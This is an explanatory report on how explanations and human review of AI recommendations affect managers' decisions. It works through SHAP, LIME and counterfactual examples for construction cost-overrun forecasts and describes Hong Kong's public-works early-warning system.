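# Explanations and human review of AI recommendations in management and project decisions

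## What managers are shown and what they are asked to do

An AI recommendation is an output of an AI system that proposes or informs a decision that a person is still free to make differently. Managers now receive such recommendations about costs, completion dates, prices, stock and which projects to fund. Organisations usually add two safeguards. One is an explanation, which accompanies the recommendation and should tell the user why the system produced it. The other is a human in the loop, a person who must approve the output, or may change it, before it takes effect. This reviewer needs grounds for rejecting a recommendation, and the explanation should help provide them.

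A project manager at a construction firm might open a scheduling tool and see that a project planned for 194 days has a 49% chance of overrunning by more than 39 days, a fifth of its planned length. The tool gives the many long lags between activities as the main reason, and offers one button to accept the forecast and move the handover date and another to change the forecast. The buttons and the particular reason are invented for this example, but the rest is based on a real product. The figures come from Oracle's *Delay Predictions Page*, which documents Construction Intelligence Cloud Advisor. According to Oracle's *Scheduling Insights Reference Guide*, the product feeds durations, labour, costs and schedule defects into a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees. It then lists "significant" factors, with a reason and a suggested remedy for each, and compares the project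 with groups of the firm's other projects. Without this information, the manager would have a black-box recommendation, with a 49% forecast and no reason for it.

### Kinds of explanation

The simplest way to explain a forecast is to use an interpretable model, in which a person can follow how inputs lead to the output, such as a table that adds six days for every late permit. Feature attribution works on more complicated models. It divides a prediction among the inputs, commonly by comparing outputs with and without each one. The manager might read that long lags added 12 percentage points to the risk and an experienced contractor subtracted five. A counterfactual explanation states what input changes would give a different output, for example that the risk would drop below 30% with four long lags instead of eleven. An example-based explanation shows similar past projects and how late each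 one finished. A written rationale is a justification that a language model produces in ordinary language.

These formats answer different questions. Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, matches attributions to "why?", counterfactuals to "how to?" and similar examples to "what else?" (XAI means explainable AI). A manager deciding whether to believe the forecast therefore needs a different kind of explanation from one who wants to know how to rescue the project.

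A list of factors on a screen can also be ambiguous, in a way that is easy to miss, about whether it describes what drove this forecast or what drives the model's forecasts in general. *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (Zhang, An and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 100 publications, uses the standard terms "local" for an explanation of a specific result and "global" for an explanation of the entire model. Contractor size might top the global list but have contributed nothing to the 49%, so a manager who mistook the global list for a local one would check the wrong thing.

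Explanations also differ in where they come from. With an interpretable model, the manager reads the calculation that produced the answer. A random forest needs a separate procedure after training, such as altering the inputs and recording how the output changes. Such a procedure can simplify or misdescribe the model. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation reflects what actually produced the output. It is a particular concern with written rationales, because a language model can write a sensible paragraph about permits and lags even if neither affected the number.

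Even a perfectly faithful explanation describes only how the model makes its forecast, and the factors the model uses may not cause the delay. Oracle's guide says users can "fine-tune" the values of significant factors to reduce their effect on delay. This is sound advice when the factor causes the delay. But if long lags are just more common in hurried plans, deleting them from the schedule will reduce the predicted delay without making the project finish any sooner.

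### Where the person stands in the process

In the most familiar arrangement, represented by the accept-or-change button, a person approves each output. The manager sees the case and the recommendation together and either follows the recommendation or overrides it by making a different decision. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) calls this the concurrent paradigm. The practical difficulty is the number of outputs to review. In four small workshops reported in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), psychologists and computer scientists had 20 minutes to check an AI system's grading of 82 student answers, or under 15 seconds per answer. Many participants tried to check every answer and found this approach ineffective and frustrating.

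A firm can instead ask the manager to decide before seeing the AI's recommendation. For example, the manager writes down a completion date, sees the AI's forecast, and may then revise the date. This preserves an independent estimate and records what the AI changed, but it takes more time, and people may stick to their first guess. Researchers like the design because it isolates the effect of the advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experimental papers and found that 20 used some version of it. Schoeffer and colleagues point out, however, that many real workflows include no independent human decision before the AI output arrives. Much of the experimental evidence therefore comes from a procedure that many managers will never use.

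With hundreds of projects running, the firm may send the manager only flagged cases. Oracle's tool, for example, can filter for projects with a delay likelihood between 75% and 100%. If the model scores a project at 10% and it will in fact run late, no one reviews it. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, published guidance titled *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). *12 Myths About Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Systems* (2025), a summary of the guidance by the law firm Fox Rothschild, calls it a myth that systems reliably hand over control in unusual situations, since most cannot accurately detect their own limits.

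In the loosest arrangement, a person supervises an AI agent, a system that carries out a chain of steps by itself, and can interrupt it. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* cites Anthropic's figures for its programming agent Claude Code, which suggest that users move towards this arrangement with practice. New users let the agent run with every action approved automatically in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. The figures don't show whether the interruptions came at the right moments.

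Some errors escape all of these reviewers because they are visible only across many cases. If forecasts for hospital projects run ten days short on average, no single forecast will look wrong. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) assigns such problems to "systemic oversight", in which developers or other specialists track results over a longer period and retrain or redesign the system. In a checklist, the EDPS (2026) asks for more formal and robust review where the risk to individuals is high, and allows lighter review elsewhere.

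### Four aims that come apart

Firms rarely state what the explanation and the reviewer are for, and at least four purposes are in play.

The most obvious reason to have managers review AI recommendations is to improve decisions, which can be judged against two very different benchmarks. Augmentation means that a human with AI outperforms the human alone, while synergy means that the pair outperforms the better of the two working alone. Augmentation may be enough for a firm whose managers used to guess completion dates, but a firm that could simply adopt the AI's forecast needs synergy, because otherwise the reviewer's time adds no accuracy. Explanations improve decisions less than their popularity suggests. In Haag's pooled experiments, adding them to AI advice produced only a small average gain.

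Trust is an attitude towards a system, while reliance is the behaviour of following or overriding its advice. Schoeffer and colleagues stress that neither guarantees the other. A manager short of time, for example, may follow a forecast without trusting it. Trust is justified when it matches how reliable the system is, which a satisfaction survey cannot establish. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants' stated reliance on the system accounted for only about 18% of the variation in how often they agreed with its advice. People who made more use of the explanations reported relying on the system more, and people who made more use of the underlying evidence reported relying on it less. These are correlations, so they do not show whether explanations increase people's confidence in the system or whether people who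 are already confident make more use of explanations.

A firm may also want its managers to retain their judgement, so that they can still estimate a completion date unaided and act on private information, meaning relevant facts they know that are not available to the model. Faas and colleagues describe experts whose work shifts from doing a task to overseeing a machine that does it. That shift could raise accuracy this year but, five years later, leave people less able to notice a bad forecast.

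Accountability means that an identifiable person answers for the decision. Clicking an approve button puts a person's name on the record, whether or not that person could have judged the forecast. Gaube and colleagues warn of oversight that gives people the responsibility but not the agency to prevent harm. A manager without the time, data or authority to change the date is in that position. A firm might still reasonably keep a reviewer for accountability alone, provided it knows that the reviewer does not improve accuracy.

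### A hundred decisions

The first of these aims is hard to judge from what managers do, as a small calculation shows. Suppose the AI forecasts only "late" or "on time" and is right in 80 of 100 cases. The manager accepts 90% of the right advice and 60% of the wrong advice. The manager then makes 72 correct decisions by following right advice and eight by rejecting wrong advice, for a total of 80, the same as the AI alone.

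The manager made two kinds of error. Accepting 12 wrong recommendations is overreliance, and rejecting eight right ones is underreliance. Overreliance often stems from automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Underreliance can stem from algorithm aversion, a reluctance to use an algorithm's advice even when it is better than one's own judgement. Adherence, the share of recommendations that the manager follows, is 84% here. It includes both the right and the wrong recommendations that the manager accepted.

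Now the firm adds an explanation. The table shows three effects it might have.

| Situation | Right advice accepted (of 80) | Wrong advice accepted (of 20) | Total accepted | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 80 | 20 | 100 | 80 |
| Manager, no explanation | 72 | 12 | 84 | 80 |
| Explanation makes all advice more persuasive | 76 | 16 | 92 | 80 |
| Explanation raises acceptance of right advice only | 76 | 12 | 88 | 84 |
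| Explanation exposes some errors | 72 | 8 | 80 | 84 |

In the third row, managers accept 92 recommendations instead of 84, but no more decisions are correct. In the last row, they accept fewer and four more decisions are correct. A firm that judged its explanations by how often managers accepted recommendations would choose the one that did not improve decisions. The acceptance rate alone is a poor measure of judgement. By the bounds that Schoeffer and colleagues derive, a manager who accepts 84 of these 100 recommendations could make anywhere from 64 to 96 correct decisions.

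If the AI is right with probability *p*, and the manager accepts a share *a* of right advice and a share *b* of wrong advice, the share of correct decisions is *pa* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *b*). Review improves on the AI alone only when the manager rejects more wrong recommendations than right ones, that is, when (1 − *p*)(1 − *b*) exceeds *p*(1 − *a*). With an AI that is right 80% of the time, the manager must reject wrong advice at more than four times the rate of right advice. The manager in the example rejects 40% of wrong advice and 10% of right advice, which is exactly four times the rate, and so does only as well as the AI alone. The required ratio rises with the AI's accuracy. At 95% accuracy it is 19 to one, and a manager who still rejects a tenth of the right advice will do worse than the AI even after catching every error.

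Accuracy can also mislead, because it can rise without the manager getting any better at telling right advice from wrong. For example, if 80 of 100 recommendations are right, a manager who cannot tell which ones are right and accepts 70% of both kinds will make 62 correct decisions. A persuasive explanation that raises acceptance to 90% of both kinds increases that to 74.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern when 240 lay participants judged used-car prices with an AI system that was right 75% of the time. Written explanations raised acceptance of right advice from 69.9% to 74.6%, while overriding of wrong advice went from 40.0% to 37.7%, a change too small to distinguish from chance. By the formula, those rates give about 62 correct decisions in 100 without explanations and 65 with them, compared with 75 for the AI alone. Showing participants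 the system's separate verdicts from the car's photographs and from its specifications raised acceptance of right advice by about as much, but overriding of wrong advice fell from 41.9% to 35.8%. *AI Knows Best?* (2025), an experiment on tutoring decisions, found written reasoning more harmful. It increased overreliance, while highlighting the relevant passages had no significant effect.

Mishra and colleagues suggest that their explanations described how the system reached its answer and added no evidence about the car. *Show me the evidence* (2026) similarly divides remedies for overreliance into those that help people understand the system and those that make them weigh the evidence themselves. The second approach did better in the papers that Raees and Papangelis reviewed. Designs that forced users to think before accepting a recommendation improved reliance, while attributions and similar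 examples mostly made no difference. Nearly all of those papers tested novices, so the result may not apply to a manager with twenty years' experience on building sites.

To fill in the table for its own managers, a firm would also have to know which recommendations were right. The software can log every click on "accept" immediately, but the firm learns whether a forecast was right only months later, and sometimes never. A manager who believes a forecast of delay and brings in a second crew may finish on time, which makes a good warning look like a false alarm.

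## Explaining a forecast of project cost overrun

A cost overrun is the amount by which a project's final cost exceeds its budget, and firms usually express it as a percentage of the budget. To forecast overruns, developers use records of finished projects to fit a model that links a project's characteristics to its overrun. The manager of a new project enters the same characteristics for that project and receives a forecast, often with a feature attribution.

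### What goes into the model

*Critical Risk Factors Affecting Time and Cost in Highway Construction*, a review of 83 studies, lists design changes and problems with contractors among the risks that researchers report most often. Developers of forecasting models look for records of both. In *Construction of An Integrated Machine Learning Model for Cost Risk Prediction*, Liu gathered 27 inputs for each of 458 finished building projects in six Chinese provinces. The inputs include the type of structure, the contract amount, labour's share of the cost, the number of subcontractors and the number of design changes. A firm might add the type of contract, because fixed-price and cost-plus contracts differ in who pays for unexpected costs. Once work has begun, the firm can use progress data to update the forecast. *Predicting project trouble using machine learning* describes such a system, which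 uses past status reports and sends alerts about projects in a large portfolio.

Liu's model sorts projects into low, medium and high risk, where high means an overrun of at least 10%. It classified 92.3% of 138 test projects correctly. When Liu trained it on older projects and tested it on the 63 most recent, accuracy was 88.9%, which is a better guide to its accuracy on future projects. Even that figure is probably too high for early forecasts, because a manager setting a budget would not yet know the volatility of material prices over the project's whole life or the final number of design changes.

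A study of price estimates at Quebec's transport ministry provides a stronger comparison with human estimators, although it doesn't cover overruns. Larocque, Boulé and Cappart (2024), in *Estimating Road Construction Costs with Explainable Machine Learning*, used data on 11,646 contracts from 2014 to 2021 to forecast unit prices for eight road-building tasks. They took the average of the three lowest bids as the true price. They compared forecasts from six kinds of model with the estimates the ministry's experts had made before the 2021 calls for tenders. The table shows the average error as a percentage of the true price.

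| Task | Ministry experts | Best model | Single decision tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surface course | 22.6 | 20.6 | 22.4 |
| Base course | 21.5 | 19.6 | 25.7 |
| Reinforcing steel | 39.0 | 26.7 | 32.1 |
| First-class excavation | 64.8 | 52.2 | 77.1 |
| Second-class excavation | 38.4 | 37.0 | 44.6 |
| Pavement sub-base | 28.3 | 20.0 | 26.0 |
| Pavement base | 22.1 | 17.0 | 20.4 |
| Site organisation | 43.4 | 82.2 | 103.2 |

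The best models beat the experts on seven tasks and did far worse on the eighth, the general organisation of the site. A single decision tree, which is interpretable if it stays small, beat the experts on only four. That difference is the practical argument for choosing a complicated model and explaining it afterwards. The difference may be a little overstated, because the "best" model for each task is the one with the lowest error in the test year itself, and this way of choosing makes the best models look more accurate than they are. The study also compared the models with experts working without them, so it can't show how well an expert would estimate with a model's forecast.

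### Dividing the forecast among the inputs

Both Liu and Larocque's team explain their models with SHAP (Shapley additive explanations), a method that Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017. SHAP adapts a rule that Shapley devised in 1953 for sharing the winnings of a cooperative game among its players. In a cost forecast, the players are the inputs, and the winnings are the difference between the project's forecast and the average forecast.

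Suppose a model's average forecast is a 10% overrun, and a manager's project has late design changes (D), an inexperienced contractor (C) and poor site access (S). The numbers here are invented. The model gives these forecasts for each combination:

| Features present | Forecast overrun |
|---|---|
| None | 10% |
| D | 18% |
| C | 14% |
| S | 12% |
| D and C | 30% |
| D and S | 20% |
| C and S | 16% |
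| D, C and S | 32% |

The manager's forecast is 32%, which is 22 points above the starting forecast of 10%. How much the late design changes contribute to that increase depends on which inputs have already been added. Added first, they raise the forecast from 10% to 18%, which is eight points. Added after the inexperienced contractor, they raise it from 14% to 30%, which is 16 points. A Shapley value is the average of an input's contributions over every order in which the inputs could be added. The contractor comes before the design changes in half of the orders, so the Shapley value of the design changes is the average of eight and 16, which is 12. The contractor adds four points without the design changes and 12 with them, for an average of eight. Poor access adds two points in every order. The three values of 12, eight and two sum to the full 22 points.

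*Sensitivity analysis of slope stability based on eXtreme gradient boosting*, which applies SHAP to a different engineering problem, gives the general formula. In slightly simpler notation, the value for input *i* is

φ(*i*) = Σ [*t*! (*n* − *t* − 1)! / *n*!] × [*f*(*T* with *i*) − *f*(*T*)]

where *n* is the number of inputs, *T* is a set of inputs that excludes *i*, *t* is the number of inputs in that set, *f* is the forecast, and the sum runs over every possible *T*. The first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the inputs in *T* come before *i*. For the late design changes, the formula gives

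⅓(18 − 10) + ⅙(30 − 14) + ⅙(20 − 12) + ⅓(32 − 16) = 12

The division is exact, but it doesn't show the manager that two of the features interact. On their own, the three features add eight, four and two points, a total of 14. The other eight points arise only when late design changes and an inexperienced contractor occur together, perhaps because such a contractor copes badly with redesign. Shapley's rule gives four of those points to each, so the manager sees +12 for design changes and +8 for the contractor. A model in which design changes always added 12 points and the contractor always added eight would produce the same display.

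The two models would support different decisions. With an experienced contractor, the forecast in the example falls by 12 points, from 32% to 20%, but the display attributes only eight points to the contractor. If the experienced contractor would cost an extra 10% of the budget, a manager who read the eight points as the possible saving would reject a change that lowers the forecast by more than it costs. Software can calculate interactions between pairs of inputs separately, but a model with Liu's 27 inputs has 351 pairs, far too many to show on a manager's screen.

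Liu's published attributions involve a further approximation. The model received 15 composite variables, each a blend of the original inputs, and Liu then divided each composite's contribution among its inputs. The resulting weights are 0.23 for material price volatility, 0.19 for construction complexity and 0.15 for the number of design changes. They are also global, averaged over all the test projects.

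### Fitting a simple model around one project

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) produces a similar list by a different method. The software makes altered copies of the manager's project, for example one with an experienced contractor and another with good access, and runs each copy through the black-box model. It then fits a simple model to the results, giving more weight to copies that closely resemble the real project, and uses the simple model's coefficients as the explanation. *Quantifying and Explaining Machine Learning Uncertainty in Predictive Process Monitoring* (2023) describes the fitting step as a penalised linear regression, meaning a straight-line fit that discourages large coefficients.

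Suppose the software in the example uses all eight combinations, halves a copy's weight for each feature it changes, and leaves out the penalty. The fitted line starts at 6.4% and adds 13.3 points for late design changes, 9.3 for the contractor and two for access. The figures for design changes and the contractor are higher than their Shapley values because LIME gives more weight to projects that resemble this one, in which design changes and inexperienced contractors usually occur together. The line gives a forecast of 31.1% for the manager's project instead of 32% because a straight line can't reproduce the interaction. SHAP values add up to the forecast when the calculation is exact, whereas LIME only approximates it.

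Much of the difference between the methods comes from how they weight the altered copies. *On the Soundness of XAI in Prognostics and Health Management (PHM)* (2023) explains that Kernel SHAP, a version of SHAP that also fits a linear model to altered copies, weights each copy by how many of the original features it keeps. Copies that keep only one feature, or leave out only one, get the most weight because they reveal the most about what a single feature contributes. LIME weights copies by their distance from the case, and the developer chooses how quickly the weights fall with distance, a choice a manager is unlikely to know about.

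Reruns can disagree because the software usually draws its copies at random. Suppose it draws only four. One run draws the full project, the project without access problems, one with only the inexperienced contractor, and one with only poor access. A straight line fits these four points perfectly and gives 16 points to design changes and four to the contractor. In the next run, the third copy has only late design changes. The line again fits perfectly but gives eight points to design changes and 12 to the contractor. The forecast is still 32%, but the main reason given for it has changed.

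Real software draws many more copies, which makes reversals this large less likely, but it also handles many more inputs. Twenty-seven inputs that are each either present or absent produce about 134 million combinations, so even thousands of copies cover a tiny fraction of them. Many SHAP tools have to sample for the same reason, although faster exact methods exist for models built from decision trees. A developer can fix the random draw so that a sampled explanation comes out the same every time, but this only hides the disagreement between runs from the manager. Running the explanation 20 times and showing how far each number moves would be more informative.

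### A counterfactual for the same project

Suppose the firm approves only projects with a forecast overrun of 20% or less. With better site access, this project's forecast would still be 30%. An experienced contractor would bring it to exactly 20%, and avoiding the late design changes would bring it to 16%, so either change alone would meet the limit. The manager also learns that replacing the contractor lowers the forecast by 12 points, which could not be seen in the Shapley display.

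If the limit is 15%, no single change is enough, but two pairs of changes are. Avoiding the design changes and replacing the contractor gives 12%, while avoiding the design changes and improving access gives 14%. Software that counts only the number of changes ranks the two pairs equally. The manager may strongly prefer one, since a temporary access road could be far cheaper than terminating a contract. The developer therefore has to include the cost of each change in the software for its counterfactuals to be useful.

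The software also needs information about which changes are still possible. If the late design changes have already happened, a counterfactual that removes them doesn't help this project. Some inputs were never under anyone's control. *Prediction of Cost Contingency in Construction Projects by Introducing Machine Learning Algorithms* (Nindartin, Park and colleagues, 2025) models the reserve that road projects in Florida need for unforeseen costs. The significant inputs were the project's amount, duration, latitude and longitude. A counterfactual could correctly show that the same project would need a smaller reserve 80 kilometres to the north, but the project team can't change the road's location.

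### Criticism from project risk management

*A multi-module explainable artificial intelligence framework for project risk management* (Badhon, Chakrabortty and colleagues, 2025) argues that SHAP, LIME and G-LIME are poorly suited to project risk. G-LIME is a variant of LIME that uses patterns in the whole dataset to make the local fit more stable. According to the paper, random sampling makes explanations inconsistent, and the methods miss non-linear interactions when there are many risk inputs. The paper also finds that they cannot represent cascades, in which one risk triggers a second, which then triggers a third.

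The objection about interactions applies only partly to SHAP. In the worked example, the total includes the eight interaction points, but the display wrongly divides them between two inputs. The objection about cascades applies more widely. If a late permit delays a design, and the delayed design forces the firm to hire whichever contractor is free, an attribution lists the permit, the design and the contractor side by side. The manager can't tell from the list that dealing with the permit early might have prevented the other problems.

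Badhon and colleagues propose a framework that changes how the software generates its copies and what it fits to them. Chakrabortty describes the steps in *Artificial Intelligence-assisted Tool To Ensure Trust And Explainability In Business Risk Management*. A neural network first learns what realistic project data look like, then generates copies of the project with a balance of high-risk and low-risk cases. Random copies might nearly all be low-risk, leaving too few examples to show what makes a project risky. The software then weights the copies by distance and fits a kernel ridge regression, which can capture curves and interactions that a straight line misses. A knowledge graph, a network of linked risk factors, records which risks depend on which others. Finally, the framework combines the results into chains that the manager can follow.

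The more flexible fit is harder to interpret. A manager can read a straight line directly because it has one coefficient per input, but a kernel ridge regression generally does not, so the software has to summarise it before anyone can use it. The chains also depend on the links in the graph being correct. If someone has wrongly recorded that poor access leads to late design changes, the display will present that mistake as part of a convincing explanation.

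Badhon and colleagues report that in extensive experiments their explanations were more consistent, stable and accurate than those of existing methods. However, an explanation could be the same on every run and still lead a manager to the wrong remedy. In the abstract, they promise project managers "actionable insights" but don't mention measuring managers' decisions, with or without the framework.

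The Quebec study involved its users somewhat more. Larocque and colleagues showed explanations based on Shapley values, decision trees and linear regression to experts who estimate costs for the ministry, and five replied. Two preferred to work only with Shapley values, one preferred decision trees, and one wanted all three methods. The fifth declined to choose because crucial inputs seemed to be missing. The researchers describe this as a favourable reception for Shapley values, which is generous given that only two of the five chose them alone. The survey also covered only preferences, so it doesn't establish whether anyone estimated a price better. *Artificial Intelligence in Project Success* (2025), which reviewed 61 articles, found that most research on AI in project management is technical and experimental, so these two groups are not unusual in lacking evidence about decisions.

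*IRAF-BRB* (Badhon, Chakrabortty and Anavatti, 2025), by three of the same researchers, instead builds an interpretable model from the start. It uses belief rules, which attach degrees of confidence to if-then statements. One rule might give high risk an 80% likelihood when a project has both late design changes and an inexperienced contractor. This would show the manager the interaction that the Shapley values concealed. The model predicted risk levels for high-rise projects with about half the squared error of the better of two other belief-rule models. That comparison doesn't show how much accuracy a firm would lose by choosing rules over a black box.

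### Whether changing the input would help

A manager who reads that late design changes added 12 points to the forecast will naturally think of freezing the design. As with deleting long lags from a schedule, a freeze will help only if the changes cause the overrun.

Suppose a firm has finished 100 projects. It rushed 50 of them, and these overran by 30%, while the other 50 overran by 10%. Rushing alone caused the difference. Late design changes occurred in 40 of the rushed projects and in ten of the others. Projects with late design changes overran by 26% on average, and those without by 14%. A model that has no record of the rush will associate late design changes with 12 extra points of overrun. It will forecast reasonably well, because projects with late changes were usually rushed. But if the firm forbids late changes and keeps rushing the same projects, its overruns will not change.

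An overrun can also cause design changes, because a team whose project is already over budget may change the design to save money. A dataset that records only the final number of changes can't show whether they caused the overrun or resulted from it.

In an example from Chakrabortty, a model predicts a high risk of delay, so the manager adds workers and extends their hours. But the real causes are a supplier in financial trouble, which is delivering materials late, and approaching severe weather. The supplier goes bankrupt, a storm hits, and the project runs late and over budget despite the extra labour. If the model has no input for the supplier's finances, an attribution method can't include them in its explanation. It divides the forecast among the inputs the model has, and the resulting list doesn't show that an important one is missing.

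Correlated inputs make attributions unreliable even as descriptions of the model. If the number of design changes and the number of change orders nearly always rise together, a model can forecast equally well from either. Retraining might move most of the credit from one to the other without changing the forecasts. Liu dropped one input from any pair whose correlation exceeded 0.85. This shortens the list of inputs, but the remaining input also gets the credit that would have gone to the dropped one.

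SHAP also has trouble with correlated inputs. To calculate a forecast "without" an input, the software usually fills the gap with values from other projects. If it ignores correlations, it may create a 40-storey tower with the budget of a house, and the model's forecast for such a building is unreliable. If it accounts for them, an input the model never uses can receive credit because it is correlated with one the model does use. Developers have to choose between these problems, and the manager sees only the resulting bar chart, not the choice behind it.

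Project datasets are often small, which makes these problems worse. Nindartin and colleagues mention earlier models that used data from 95 high-rise projects in Iran and from 30 building projects. If a fifth of the 95 projects had late design changes, a fifth had an inexperienced contractor, and the two were unrelated, only about four projects would have had both. An interaction like the eight-point one in the example would be estimated from those four projects, and a single unusual project among them could create or erase it.

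Gunarani, Rajkumar and colleagues (2026), in *A Machine Learning-Driven Framework for Sector-Specific Construction Cost Overrun Prediction and Mitigation*, used 70 questionnaire answers from engineers, contractors and owners, keeping a fifth for testing. Their random forest accounted for 80% of the variation in the outcome, and they used SHAP to identify what drives overruns. However, the inputs are people's ratings of possible causes, so the attributions can show what respondents associate with overruns, which may differ from what made their projects expensive. The reported scores also call for caution, because three other models scored exactly 0.010, 0.015 and 0.020 below the random forest, both overall and in every sector. Separate tests would be very unlikely to produce such regular gaps.

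An attribution has to be interpreted before it can suggest a remedy, as the example of location shows. In Quebec, westerly sites raised the forecast price of the pavement sub-base. Larocque and colleagues explain this by weak competition among contractors in some western areas and by heavy traffic, which slows the work, in others. A ministry could respond to weak competition by attracting more bidders, and to heavy traffic by scheduling work at night. The attribution to longitude is the same in both cases, and both explanations required knowledge of the region.

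To learn whether a remedy works, a firm has to compare projects that received it with similar projects that did not. It could freeze the design early on a random half of its new projects and compare the overruns. *Towards Public Administration Research Based on Interpretable Machine Learning* (2026) strongly favours wider use of these models, but holds that they complement causal inference methods rather than replace them. An attribution can suggest which remedy to try first. Few firms build enough similar projects to run a trial quickly, though, so managers will often have to combine weaker comparisons with their own knowledge of the work.

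### Finding errors and attaching evidence

Defenders of attributions can reply that an explanation can be useful without identifying causes. It can show that a model relies on something it shouldn't, so that developers can correct the model before a manager acts on its forecasts. For this purpose, developers need a faithful description of the model.

The SHAP attribution for a model in *Advancing Digital Project Management Through AI* (Lekraik and Ojekemi, 2025) helps explain the model's remarkably high accuracy. The model accounted for nearly 98% of the variation in cost overruns in its test data. SHAP ranked actual cost as the most influential input, and planned cost was also an input. Since an overrun is the difference between actual and planned cost, the model probably had most of the information needed to calculate it directly. If "actual cost" meant the final figure, no manager could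 have used the model while there was still time to act. If it meant spending to date, the model would be more useful, but its score would still be weak evidence of how well it could forecast overruns before work begins.

Lekraik and Ojekemi did not treat the dominance of actual cost as a fault. They write that it "aligns with domain expectations", and they suggest using high attributions to trigger early warnings. The attribution showed the model's reliance on actual cost, but readers could recognize this as a likely fault only if they asked whether actual cost would be available at the time of the forecast.

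The Quebec researchers had an expert do this kind of checking on nine patterns in the model for reinforcing steel. Eight made sense, such as lower unit prices for larger quantities. The ninth was surprising because prices were lower in the east, although most suppliers are in the south-west. This might be a data error, the effect of a missing input or a real feature of the market, and the researchers recommend further investigation. One weakness of this review as a test is that an expert can usually think of a reason for a pattern after seeing it. For example, northerly sites cost more in the steel model, which the expert put down to transport, but less in the sub-base model, where the explanation was healthier competition.

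Love, Matthews and colleagues (2022) warn in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Construction* that simplified explanations can give users a "false sense of comprehension", and that an interpretation can be no better than the model it explains. They advise developers to start with simple, interpretable models and add complexity in steps, measuring the gain from each. With data on a few hundred projects or fewer, the simple model may well be good enough.

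*Integrating Evidence into the Design of XAI and AI-based Decision Support Systems* (2024) argues that work on explainable AI in construction has paid little attention to the evidence behind its explanations, and it offers a framework for bringing evidence into the design of decision tools. In the worked example, a display that followed this idea might show, next to the 12 points for late design changes, how many comparable past projects had such changes and the range of their overruns. It could also show how much the 12 points varied between reruns, and whether the firm had ever tried an early design freeze and, if so, with what result.

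A manager who learned that only four past projects combined late design changes with an inexperienced contractor would have a reason to doubt the forecast, which the attribution alone does not provide. The manager could also look up those four projects and ask the people who ran them what went wrong. Making people weigh the evidence also worked better in the experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed. But such a display requires records of when each design change happened, who asked for it and why, and what the manager did after the last warning, and many firms don't keep them.

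## Hong Kong's early-warning system for public works

Hong Kong's government uses spending records from hundreds of finished construction projects to identify current projects that may be in trouble. The Development Bureau, which oversees the city's public works, has run its Project Surveillance System on Category A projects since October 2018, according to the Hong Kong Polytechnic University's page *Recent Consultancy Projects*. Category A projects have funding approval from the legislature's Finance Committee and are ready for construction.

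### Spending curves and coloured flags

A construction project usually spends slowly at first, quickly in the middle and slowly again at the end. In *Reference Class Forecasting for Hong Kong's Major Roadworks Projects*, Flyvbjerg, Hon and Fok (2016) give the typical spending of a five-year project as 6% of its final cost in the first year, then 22%, 43%, 23% and 6% in the next four. Projects vary around this pattern. The surveillance system gives each current project a percentile, which is the share of comparable finished projects that had spent less by the same stage.

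Karlene Agard, a co-author of the main paper on the system, describes its data and flags in *Artificial Intelligence*, an article for the Association for Project Management. The records covered HK$450 billion of spending on projects whose construction times added up to 2,700 years. Buildings up to 150 metres high had a different spending pattern from taller ones. For other works, the pattern depended on whether the planned duration was above or below six years.

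Suppose a department is building a road with an approved estimate of HK$1 billion and a planned duration of five years. By the end of year two, a typical project has spent 28% of its final cost. But Hong Kong's projects finish about 15% under budget on average, so this is about 24% of the approved estimate. A system that ignored this difference would make ordinary projects look slow. APM reports that the developers measured spending against both the planned and the final cost. The table applies the system's real bands to this road, but the spending limits are invented.

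| Percentile among past projects | Flag | Road's spending by end of year two | Who responds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 5th | Red | Under HK$100 million | Senior meeting chaired by the Permanent Secretary for Development (Works) |
| 5th to 30th | Amber | HK$100–190 million | Head of the department |
| 30th to 70th | Green | HK$190–290 million | No special review |
| 70th to 95th | Amber | HK$290–410 million | Head of the department |
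| Above 95th | Red | Over HK$410 million | Senior meeting chaired by the Permanent Secretary for Development (Works) |

The road project has spent HK$80 million, so it gets a red flag. The flag would be amber at HK$150 million and green at HK$250 million. Slow spending matters because it can mean the work is late, and because money reserved for a project that won't use it could have paid for another.

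The bands also determine roughly how many projects get flags. If current projects spend like past ones, 10% will be red, 50% amber and 40% green. Thian (2025) reports in *Hong Kong takes a platform approach to spawn innovations* that the Bureau's central data platform covers more than 200 projects. With 200 projects, about 20 would go to the senior meeting and 100 to heads of department, even if their spending varied no more than usual.

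### The outside view

The system applies an older method, reference class forecasting, to projects that are already under way. The forecaster chooses a class of similar past projects, finds the distribution of their results, and compares the new project with it. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky argued in the 1970s that people who plan from the details of their own project, taking an "inside view", tend to underestimate its cost and duration. An "outside view" starts from the results of similar projects.

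The Development Bureau commissioned a trial of the method in 2012, using 25 large road projects. Flyvbjerg and colleagues found that, at the first official estimate, a budget needed 13% on top of the basic cost for a 50% chance of being enough and 44% for an 80% chance. By the time a project reached Category A, the figures were −1% and 14%.

To check the figures for the first estimate, the researchers removed one road at a time, recalculated the two percentages from the others, and checked whether each would have covered the missing road's cost. The lower percentage was enough for nine of the 18 roads and the higher one for 14, which they took as evidence that the method was robust. But any 18 different numbers would give similar results. When each is removed in turn, exactly nine are below the median of the other 17, and the same procedure at the 80% level always gives 13 or 14. A real test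 would apply the percentages to roads that finished later.

### What a manager can check

A percentile is an example-based explanation. With access to the records, the road's manager can count how many past projects had spent less than 8% of their estimates after two years, and look for any that don't belong in the comparison. The manager doesn't need a feature attribution or any knowledge of machine learning to do this. The explanation is also faithful, because the comparison the manager checks is the calculation that produced the flag.

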